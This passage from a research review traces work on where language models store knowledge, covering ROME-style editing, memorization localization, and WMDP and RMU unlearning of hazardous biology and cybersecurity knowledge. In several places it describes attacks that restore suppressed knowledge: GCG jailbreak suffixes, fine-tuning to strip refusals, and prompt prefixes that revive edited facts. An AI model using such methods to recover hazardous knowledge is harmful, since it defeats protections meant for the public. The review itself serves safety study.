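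Their example was truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer (32 per layer). An existing method, inference-time intervention, trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. For each selected head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones, and adds a multiple of the result to the head's output while the model writes.

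At first this looked like a clear case of localization. Wang and Veitch applied the same intervention to 16 randomly chosen sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did far better than the random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

But the method uses the same data to find the heads and to compute the changes. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, the computed change will be mostly noise, and adding it won't do much. Editing the random heads might therefore have failed because the changes were bad, rather than because the heads were bad places to edit.

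To separate the two, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each site. They trained small changes to the chosen heads' contributions on pairs of true and false answers to the same question. With this stronger edit, changing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention outputs throughout the model. But changing the same random heads that had failed before often worked just as well, so the selected heads' success was not good evidence that truthfulness resides in them.

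Sixteen heads might give an editor too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 heads at random and trained an edit for each one alone. Five of them matched the result of training the whole set, and the classifiers had not selected any of those five. If the 24 are representative, around 200 heads in this model could each match that result alone.

This result comes from one model and one set of 817 trick questions, so it doesn't rule out that some behaviors are localized. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency rather than a single fact like the location of the Space Needle, and the selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit at a site doesn't establish that the site is special unless the same edit fails elsewhere. ROME succeeded at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tried, so its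 success at one layer doesn't show that the layer is special.

### Looking for memorized text without an editor

A more powerful editor makes it harder to learn where a fact is stored, because it can write a new answer almost anywhere in the model. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) avoided this problem by not using trained editors. It compared five methods of finding the neurons responsible when a model recites a passage nearly word for word.

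In their first test, they chose where the information would be stored. They took 156 sentences defining things that had become well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the model's value vectors and trained only those until the model memorized the sentence. Then they checked how many of the corresponding neurons each method could find.

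All five methods did much better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, a technique from research on shrinking networks. It trains a switch for each neuron to keep the sentence predictable with as few neurons on as possible. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the value vectors and the method could select 0.5% of the neurons, it found 68% to 94% of the right ones, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Integrated gradients, the technique used in the original search for knowledge neurons, found 85% in the smallest model but only 30% to 40% in the three larger ones.

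So localization methods can find where information is stored, at least when researchers have forced it into a few vectors, as they did here. Ordinary training can spread it anywhere.

The second test used passages that models had memorized in their original training. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so Chang and colleagues silenced the neurons each method named and measured the damage. Silencing a neuron removes its contribution and can't add anything new, so they reasoned that it would erase a passage only if the method had found the right neurons. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, software licenses and the digits of pi.

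In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, silencing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete had chosen for a memorized passage lowered the model's accuracy on that passage by 57.7 percentage points, from nearly 100%, and its accuracy on other memorized passages by 14.7 points. Silencing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients had a smaller effect on both, lowering accuracy by 32.3 points on the target passage and 4.9 points on the others. Silencing the same number of neurons at random changed accuracy by about 0.2 points.

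None of the methods erased one passage cleanly. The side effects were worst among related texts. In GPT-2 XL, silencing the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and the neurons for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped. Chang and colleagues suggested that the methods may be too imprecise, or that the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them. If the model does share neurons this way, a company that silenced them to delete one person's address would also damage its model's memory of other people's addresses.

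The passages were also spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, silencing a small share of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased much more of a passage than silencing the same total number of neurons in one layer. The exception was the first layer, where silencing that many neurons damaged the model's memory of every passage.

These results make the finding of Hase and colleagues easier to interpret. Localization can identify parts of a network that contribute to what it has memorized, even if changing the network's answer doesn't require editing those parts. However, reciting a passage isn't the same as knowing a fact, and Chang and colleagues themselves distinguish the two.

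### Choosing the site by trial

If a trace can't be used to choose which layer to edit, researchers can try many layers and keep the best. The largest such search covered in this report is in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which used plain fine-tuning, a method that earlier editing papers had treated as a weak baseline.

Part of fine-tuning's weakness came from how researchers had run it. They trained the model on one fact until it learned that fact, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through the whole set of facts repeatedly, as in ordinary training. This raised one common variant's success rate on 1,000 ZsRE facts from 75.3% to 99.7% in LLaMA3-8B, and from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral-7B.

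They then searched for the best site to train. In each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, they tested five options: the whole layer, the attention part, the whole MLP, the MLP matrix that expands the hidden state, and the MLP matrix that holds the value vectors. They trained each of the resulting 160 sites in a separate run on the same 1,000 facts. They searched Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in the same way.

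Nearly every site in all three models could take the new facts. The matrix of value vectors, which is also the one ROME edits, was the most reliable across layers, but attention worked too. The sites differed in other respects:

- Edits carried over to reworded questions best in early layers, around 3 to 8, with a second and smaller peak around layers 20 to 25.
- General abilities, such as arithmetic and translation, survived best when the researchers trained a single MLP matrix, and in later layers.
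- Training a whole layer or a whole MLP gave better results on reworded questions than training one matrix, but did more harm to general abilities.

No site was best at everything, so Yang and colleagues put general abilities first, reasoning that extra training examples can improve results on reworded questions. They chose the value-vector matrix in layer 22 for LLaMA, all of layer 23 for Mistral, and the value-vector matrix in layer 6 for Qwen. Hase and colleagues had already noticed a similar trade-off in GPT-J. Editing later layers did less damage to the model's other descriptions of the subject, but most of their other scores were better with edits to earlier layers.

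With these sites, fine-tuning beat the locate-then-edit methods. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B gave the new answer in 99.0% of cases, compared with 64.5% for AlphaEdit and 26.2% for MEMIT, and its general abilities were almost unchanged. Fine-tuning also had a 99.8% success rate with 100,000 edits to the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The fine-tuned models were less reliable on reworded questions. Qwen answered 57.6% of them correctly, and LLaMA answered only 11.8% correctly after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

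Much of this margin comes from the better training procedure rather than the choice of site alone. A further test suggests that the exact site matters little for making a model give a new answer. A full search of Qwen2.5-72B would have taken too much computation, so Yang and colleagues reused the result from the small model. They tried layer 6 again, and also layer 19 of 80, which is at the same relative depth as layer 6 in the small model. Both gave success rates of about 99% on 1,000 facts.

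### No site that is best for everything

The early peak for reworded questions gives some support to tracing. *Moir* (2026), which introduces an editing method, traced Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of LLaMA3-8B, and found that factual recall was concentrated in layers 2 to 8. Those are almost the same layers in which Yang and colleagues' edits generalized best. An averaged trace might therefore be a reasonable guide to which band of layers to edit in a given model, a much weaker claim than that it locates individual facts. But Yang and colleagues saw the same early peak in all three models, so starting with the early layers by default would have worked as well.

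*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) complicates even that rule. Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama-3.1-8B invented facts by training adapters (small added components) in only the early, middle or late layers. Training in the late layers worked best. The model then answered direct and reworded questions correctly 52.1% of the time, compared with 32.4% after training in the early layers. On questions that required using the fact in a new way, the scores were 63.1% and 20.4%. Late layers also beat early ones on these questions in four other models.

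This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found early layers best for generalization. Both results can be right because the experiments differ much. Ramnauth and Scassellati used 25 facts instead of 1,000, trained a quarter of the layers at a time, and used adapters instead of changing the original weights. The best layers to edit apparently depend on the editing method as well as the model.

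The best layers to train also depend on what the model is learning. The model learned new words for familiar concepts most easily in the early layers, answering 97.2% of questions correctly, nearly as many as with adapters in every layer. For procedures with several ordered steps, the middle layers gave the best balance. With training there, the model applied a procedure in new situations 62.4% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the early layers. Hazardous knowledge is often procedural, so layers that suit single facts may not suit it. However, all these tasks used synthetic examples, and results differed more between models than between kinds of learning.

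Several editing methods from 2026 no longer edit a fixed layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. It tests every block of four neighboring layers on 500 facts set aside for choosing layers, because the default layers from earlier work did not transfer reliably among its four models. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) compares three choices of layers on LLaMA3-8B. Editing the layer that ROME uses worked worst, editing a layer chosen by a selection algorithm worked better, and editing that layer together with its neighbors worked best.

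Trying every site takes a lot of computation. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) investigates whether editing a single layer might work nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact, and proposes analyzing gradients to find that single layer without many rounds of trial edits. *Moir* still uses tracing to choose the layers to edit in six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces Gemma-2-2B and chooses layers 3 to 10, but also compares eight candidate bands of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

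Trying edits at different sites shows which site is best only for the outcomes measured. Yang and colleagues measured whether the new answer appeared, whether it survived rewording of the question and whether the model kept its general abilities. They had no reason to measure whether anyone could still recover the old answer. An edit to layer 22 leaves the first 21 layers unchanged, so whatever they computed about the old fact is still available to someone with access to the model's internal states. The site that scored best for adding a fact to LLaMA3-8B could easily be one of the worst for removing one.

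## 2024: Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Developers usually train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model can still produce the answers, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get it to comply. In March 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues) proposed removing the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak would gain a user little. The team, from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many universities and companies, released a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it.

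### The safety case

Li and colleagues' argument assumes that a company keeps the model's weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. An attacker can try to jailbreak the model, or can pay to fine-tune it through the company's own service until it stops refusing. Leaving dangerous texts out of the original training data wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker could supply them during fine-tuning. But the company can run unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before the model goes into service.

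Li and colleagues concede that malicious users who download an unlearned model could easily put the hazardous knowledge back. In their own test, further training on cybersecurity text restored an unlearned model's score on cybersecurity questions. For open models, they therefore claim only that unlearning stops people from misusing the model as released.

Unlearning also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as security engineers and vaccine researchers. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, which requires the model's provider to check who its customers are. They thought biology suited unlearning better than cybersecurity, because some biological topics, such as the history of weapons programs, are of little use for defense. They also wrote chemistry questions, but did not try to remove chemistry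 knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

The case for unlearning assumes that it removes knowledge from the model. If a method only suppresses the knowledge, it amounts to a refusal that is harder to bypass. That may be useful, but a jailbroken model could still reveal the knowledge.

### Testing for knowledge that nobody should publish

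WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. A public test of how to build a weapon would help people build one, so the questions cover knowledge close to the hazard: research that comes before it, topics next to it, or components of it. Li and colleagues expected that a model that lost this surrounding knowledge would also lose the most dangerous part.

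Specialists described the stages of an attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The team removed anything a specialist flagged as sensitive, had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

This process left 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and the team used them to test the proxy. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, but the two sets came from the same writers and process, so both could easily omit the same hazardous knowledge.

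The benchmark exists in two versions, which papers often cite interchangeably. The first, from March 2024, has 4,157 questions and comes with a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* published at ICML 2024 has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with RMU. A later revision of the paper, which cites a 2025 White House plan, again gives 4,157 questions and CUT in its abstract.

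### Two losses on a hidden state

CUT and RMU disrupt the hidden states partway through the network, so the later layers receive states they can't use. Gradient ascent instead works on the model's output.

To run RMU, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks a layer. The developer also draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training, and chooses a number c that makes it much longer. On hazardous text, training pulls the hidden state at that layer toward c·u:

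forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

Here h_new is the hidden state in the model under training, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The target is the same for every token, so if training reached it exactly, the next layer would receive identical hidden states for sentences about two different viruses. Li and colleagues also found that making the hidden states in earlier layers very large was enough to make them hard for later layers to process.

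On ordinary text, training holds the hidden state where it was in the frozen copy, h_old:

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

The developer minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with the state (1, −2) contributes 5² + 10² = 125 to the forget loss. If an ordinary token's state has drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9), its retain loss is 0.02, but an α of 1,200 raises its contribution to the total loss to 24. Because even small changes to ordinary text add this much to the loss, training has to change how the model processes hazardous text while affecting little else. The best value of α varies widely between models. For CUT, a search selected 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for the larger Yi-34B.

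CUT trained the model to shift its hidden states on hazardous text in a "novice" direction, calculated as the difference between its hidden states on prompts that cast it as a novice in a hazardous subject and on prompts that cast it as an expert. RMU used a random direction instead, which worked about as well, so disrupting the model's hidden states is apparently enough to lower its score without steering it toward ignorance. On the smaller question set, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its general knowledge score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

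Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, training alternates between the two subjects with each update.

For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub and kept passages that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detailed offensive content. The training never used the test questions themselves, because the aim was to unlearn a whole field from a sample of it. The biology questions are a fairly easy test of this, since the sample included the papers that the specialists had used to write them.

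The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also prepared harmless biology and computer science texts, but the method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Otherwise, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to unlearn.

### What Zephyr-7B lost

The table gives the results for the first version, including three older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues adapted for comparison. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects, also with four choices per question. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's conversation.

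| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.4% | 37.3% | 51.9% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |

Random guessing gives a score of 25%. If Zephyr-7B guesses at random whenever it can't answer a question, its biology score of 65.5% before unlearning means that it could answer about 54% of the questions without guessing, and its score of 29.3% afterward means that it could answer about 6%. On cybersecurity it could answer only about 24% before unlearning, so there was much less to remove. Its chemistry score, which the unlearning was not meant to lower, fell from 44.2% to 40.5%.

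The drop on MMLU is small because it is an average over 57 subjects, but the losses in some subjects were larger. The model lost less than a point in college biology and three points in college computer science. Its score in virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing, and its score in computer security fell from 63% to 50%. The virology and computer security questions are ones a student might meet in an introductory course. Yi-34B's score in computer security fell further, from 84% to 46%.

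Specificity was also poor for a less sensitive subject. When Li and colleagues used CUT to make Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law, its score on those subjects fell to 22.9%, but its score in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. CUT was more specific with physics, lowering the model's physics score to 22.2% and its mathematics score by only about one point. How well a subject can be removed without harming others seems to depend on how much it has in common with them, and a retain set of general Wikipedia text does little to distinguish the knowledge to remove from the related knowledge to keep.

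The three older methods did worse on almost every measure, though the comparison was somewhat biased in CUT's favor. LLMU relies on gradient ascent. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SCRUB was designed for image classifiers and was already known to perform poorly when the developer has only a fraction of the relevant training data, as was the case here.

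SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) is the most interesting of the three for the question of location, because it chooses specific weights to change. It finds individual weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, and shrinks them. The model's MMLU score fell by 17 points, while its biology score was still 55.2%. This gave safety researchers no reason to prefer localized unlearning, but it doesn't show that the approach must fail. SSD came from image classification, and Li and colleagues tried only one way of measuring importance.

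Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the scores might have missed. They trained a linear probe on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's hidden states, did only slightly better than chance at every layer of the RMU models. They then attacked the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. The original model complied within 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

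They took these results as evidence that RMU did more than superficially mask knowledge, though they also wrote that a method confined to three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The evidence was thin because the attack used one prompt from each subject, and a simple probe can miss information that a stronger one would find. Over the next two years, other researchers tested RMU much more rigorously.

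### Did safety unlearning descend from fact editing?

RMU at first appears to build on ROME because it came two years later and also changes MLP layers, and because Li and colleagues cite the ROME paper. How much it draws on ROME depends on whether one compares the methods' goals, their assumptions about how knowledge is stored, or their algorithms.

The goal of unlearning hazardous knowledge came mostly from outside research on model editing. Li and colleagues trace unlearning back to privacy law and to Cao and Yang. They list ROME, alongside the gradient ascent of Jang and colleagues, as earlier work on erasing particular samples or facts rather than whole fields of knowledge. They took the forget set and the retain set from the privacy tradition, but not its retraining standard. Instead, they judged their method by low scores on WMDP and unchanged scores on other tests. They cite a 2021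 list of open problems in machine learning safety, which is older than ROME, for the idea that unlearning makes a model inherently safer.

The influence of earlier work is clearest in the assumptions about where models store knowledge. The paper explains that CUT changes only the MLP layers, "as those encode knowledge in the model". It cites no source for this, and by 2024 it hardly needed to, because work by Geva, Meng and their colleagues had made the idea commonplace. The text on RMU does cite Meng and colleagues for the broader idea that a model's internal representations encode knowledge of the world.

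RMU may change the same matrix that ROME edits, the MLP output matrix, which holds the value vectors. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a 2024 training program, states that the released implementation of RMU changes only the MLP output matrices. The note also gives layer 7 as the chosen layer for Zephyr-7B. Because RMU also changes the two layers before the chosen one, it changes layers 5 to 7 in that model, which are inside the range that MEMIT edits in GPT-J.

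However, Li and colleagues chose the layers by trial and error, not by tracing. For CUT, they tried target layers from the third to the last and kept what worked. They limited the changes to three adjacent layers because this was enough in practice. They chose which part of a layer to change based on the belief that MLP layers hold knowledge. They don't mention the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed, but their approach is consistent with it.

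As algorithms, ROME and RMU have little in common:

| | ROME | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| What it targets | One fact about one subject | Any text that resembles the forget set |
| How the developer finds the layer | Causal tracing, averaged over many facts | Trial |
| The vector it writes | One that produces a chosen new answer | A random one |
| How it computes the change | An exact formula | Gradient descent |
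| What stands for knowledge worth keeping | Statistics from Wikipedia text | Hidden states on Wikipedia text |

Li and colleagues credit their technique to representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's hidden states for concepts such as honesty and steers the model by adding them. They contrast this with interpretability research that intervenes on individual neurons. In a later overview, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It classes DEPN, the method for silencing privacy neurons, as a neuron-level method that assumes knowledge sits in a small set of neurons, and RMU as a representation-level method. CUT's novice direction fits this lineage well, but RMU's random vector fits it less well because it doesn't represent any concept.

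RMU and ROME may resemble each other more closely in what the finished models do. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* proposes that neurons that fired on hazardous text still do, since their input weights are unchanged, but that training has turned their value vectors toward the random direction. The neurons would then add junk to the hidden state on hazardous topics. In the notation used for ROME, the change to each matrix would be roughly the random vector times a row of numbers, large for the neurons active on hazardous text and small for the rest. ROME's rank-one update has the same form. But preliminary checks of the proposal were inconclusive, and even if it is right, the resemblance is a result of RMU's training and was not copied from ROME.

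Safety unlearning took from fact editing the general idea that MLP layers store knowledge, but not a method for locating particular pieces of it. RMU's design does not depend on causal tracing, so tracing's failure to predict good editing sites did not directly undermine it. For the same reason, RMU's low scores are not evidence that anyone had located hazardous knowledge.

### WMDP scores in 2026

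Researchers still use WMDP as a standard test, but on the small models where most of the comparisons began it no longer separates methods well. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Zephyr-7B in December 2025:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| SRMU | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |

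Adaptive RMU adjusts the length of the target vector to the size of the model's hidden states. Chen and colleagues' SRMU compares how active each component of the hidden state is on forget and retain text, and by default pushes hardest on the components most tied to the forget text. Models trained with any of the three methods score within four points of chance on both subjects, so a better method could lower the scores only slightly.

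Chen and colleagues made the task harder by replacing the Wikipedia text in the retain set with harmless text from the same field as the hazardous text. As a result, 20.8% of the distinct words in the biology retain set and 27.5% of those in the cybersecurity set also appeared in the forget set. They report that the older methods broke down under these conditions while SRMU kept working. This setup is closer to what a hospital or a security firm would need, and it concerns the weakness that Li and colleagues had seen in virology and computer security.

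A score below chance is not a sign of more thorough forgetting than a score at chance. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a method that traces and dampens selected MLP neurons. The treated model scored 14.2 on the economics questions that accompany WMDP, which they count as the strongest forgetting in their comparison. A model that knew no economics would score about 25% on four-choice questions. One that reliably does worse may still have information about the right answer and be avoiding it, or it may have stopped giving usable answers.

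A low score also doesn't show that the weights no longer contain the knowledge. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) leave every weight unchanged. Their system compares each question with stored examples of the topics to forget and, when it finds a match, rotates the model's hidden state away from them. They report that this works on WMDP, but acknowledge that the content stays in the model's parameters. The benchmark therefore measures what a model reveals when asked a particular kind of question.

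The multiple-choice format limits the test even further. The usual procedure only checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. A model whose hidden states are full of noise will pick letters more or less at random, regardless of what knowledge remains in its weights. In the examples in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B answered hazardous questions with line breaks and sentence fragments, which is not how a model behaves when it has never read about a subject. In a reply to the note, a contributor to the WMDP paper wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

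Some WMDP questions test skills rather than isolated facts, and some repeat the same facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* uses a version of WMDP that filters out both. Repeated facts are a problem when an experiment retrains a model on some of the questions and tests it on the rest, because the model could learn a test answer directly from the training questions.

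High scores are just as hard to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know every fact in the benchmark but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps an attack requires. It may also have memorized the open-access papers behind many of the biology questions without understanding them. They describe WMDP as a static test that cannot keep up with changing threats, and warn that relying on it alone could create a false sense of safety. They suggest that open-ended conversations would be a better way to assess future models.

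## 2024 to 2026: Incomplete removal and the return of localization

From 2024 on, several groups looked inside unlearned and edited models for knowledge that seemed to have been removed, and mostly found it. Their results renewed interest in localization, because a method that changes the wrong part of a network could score well while leaving the knowledge in place.

### Concepts that unlearning left in the weights

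In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues compared models' value vectors before and after unlearning. They read each vector as a ranking of the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues had done. In LLaMA 2 7B Chat, one vector in layer 20 gives high scores to "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call this a concept vector and argue that thorough unlearning of Harry Potter would have to change it. That seems right, since a model never trained on text about Harry Potter would have no such vector.

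The researchers searched LLaMA and OLMo 7B, which each have 352,256 value vectors. An automatic filter discarded 30% of the vectors in every layer. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialized topic, and the researchers reviewed the highest-rated vectors by hand. They used only middle and upper layers because vectors in early layers mostly stood for something general, such as Italian culture or plural verbs.

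A vector can be associated with words about Harry Potter without affecting what the model writes about him. To test for an effect, the researchers added random noise to each candidate vector, left all other weights unchanged, and asked the model ten questions about the concept. They kept the vector only if these answers changed much more than the answers about five other concepts. About a fifth of the LLaMA candidates and a quarter of the OLMo candidates failed this test. That left 285 concept vectors, 105 in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo.

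They then unlearned each concept with several methods. The table gives the results for LLaMA. The second column shows the overlap between a vector's top tokens before and after unlearning, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The other columns give BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences the model's answers share with its answers from before unlearning, also from 0 to 1. Ideally, the first two numbers would be low and the last one high.

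| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU at the concept's layer | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, meaningless answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, maximum uncertainty | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

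Gradient ascent and DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another) changed the answers a great deal, but about 199 of a typical vector's top 200 tokens stayed the same. Both methods also changed answers about other concepts almost as much. RMU's figure of 0.999 is less informative because RMU trains only three adjacent layers, so it could hardly have changed most of these vectors, whatever it did to the knowledge.

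Needle adds noise to a single concept vector, which makes up less than 0.001% of the model's weights. It is not a practical method, because the researchers have to specify the vector. After the noise was added, answers about the concept shared only about half their word sequences with the original answers, while other answers barely changed. The vector clearly matters, but the model could often still answer questions about the concept, so other weights must also contribute.

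Needle probably doesn't erase anything, although Hong and colleagues describe it as erasure. Their similarity figures for LLaMA imply that the added noise was about five times as long as the original vector. After the change, the neuron adds a large random vector to the hidden state whenever the concept comes up, much as RMU is meant to do with whole layers. When asked which school Harry Potter attends, the model produced "Harry Pot R P" followed by more fragments. Setting the vector to zero would have been a cleaner test of what it had stored.

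Hong and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on ten concepts whose vectors were especially specific to them. In the original LLaMA model, the concept neurons had an average activation of 2.50 on ordinary questions about their concepts. Unlearning with DPO lowered this to 1.42, and the automated attack GCG raised it to 2.92. Hong and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks get around unlearning by reactivating the stored knowledge. But GCG raised the activation by about the same amount in the original model, to 4.02, so the increase isn't specific to unlearned models. Another attack put a Wikipedia passage about the concept into the prompt, and a model could answer from that passage without using stored knowledge.

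The benchmark covers only concepts with an easily recognizable vector, so it can't show how much of a model's knowledge is stored this way. A concept vector also stands for a whole topic. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer might want to remove instructions for building a computer virus but keep the model's general knowledge of computers, which would require a finer method.

### Edits that fail when the prompt names the old answer

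Edited models can also go back to their old answers. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used ROME to make LLaMA3-8B-Instruct name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model gave the new answer to the plain prompt, but answered "Joe Biden" again when the researchers put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of that prompt. They call an edit that fails in this way superficial.

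Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of prefix: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. With the Wikipedia prefix, LLaMA returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after editing with ROME, 53% with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit. On the plain prompts, all three methods had succeeded every time. The test set included only cases that met the researchers' definition of a superficial edit, so these percentages are not failure rates for edits in general.

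To find out where the old answer came from, they ran the edited model with and without the prefix and copied single hidden states from one run into the other. In the early layers, at the last token of the subject, a state from the run with the prefix made the new answer less likely but did little to raise the probability of the old one. In the later layers, at the end of the prompt, a state from that run made the old answer more likely than the new one. Some attention heads in those later layers were adding the old answer. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP layers, so they leave these heads unchanged.

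The old answer is part of every prefix, so some of these heads may have copied it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues argue that copying is not the full explanation. They broke down the heads' output matrices into separate directions and found that a few encode the original fact. They report the same pattern of heads and directions in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact. If they are right, a developer who edits only MLP layers can leave a second route to the old answer intact.

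Unlearning hazardous knowledge has a similar weakness. Researchers have largely reversed the kind of unlearning that lowers WMDP scores, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) classifies these methods as shallow.

### Where a model looks a fact up and where it turns it into an answer

One explanation for incomplete removal is that unlearning usually changes the wrong part of the network. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024, published at ICML 2025) starts from the 2023 account of recall by Geva and colleagues, in which early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and later components extract the one needed to answer the prompt. If unlearning breaks only the extraction, the fact is still in the hidden state and a differently worded question may bring it out, whereas breaking the lookup keeps the fact from getting there.

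Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They also used facts from CounterFact that a model assigned a probability above 50%.

For the athletes, the researchers located the lookup layers with probes that predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers took the MLPs in those layers as the lookup site. They left out some attention heads in the same range that also affected the result.

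Probes of this kind need a small set of possible answers, which CounterFact doesn't have. For that dataset, the researchers used path patching, which corrupts the signal on a single route between two components and measures how the output changes. They first looked for components that directly affected how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one, and called these the extraction mechanism. Then they looked for the MLPs that most affected the answer through that mechanism, and treated those as the lookup site.

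They compared the lookup site with sites chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. Both rank components by their effect on the model's output. Each method selected the same number of weights. For further comparison, they trained random components, all the MLP layers or the whole model.

Guo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to the selected weights. To edit a fact, they minimized the sum of three losses. One made the new answer likely, one preserved the other facts in the dataset, and one preserved the model's predictions on general text. To unlearn a fact, they replaced the first loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. This loss falls from about 2.3 when p is 90% to 0.01 when p is 1%, so its effect on the weights shrinks as the model forgets, unlike in plain gradient ascent.

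One experiment trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player, using prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". The table shows how often the models still named basketball in response to that prompt and to a multiple-choice question, along with their general knowledge score.

| Weights trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
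| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
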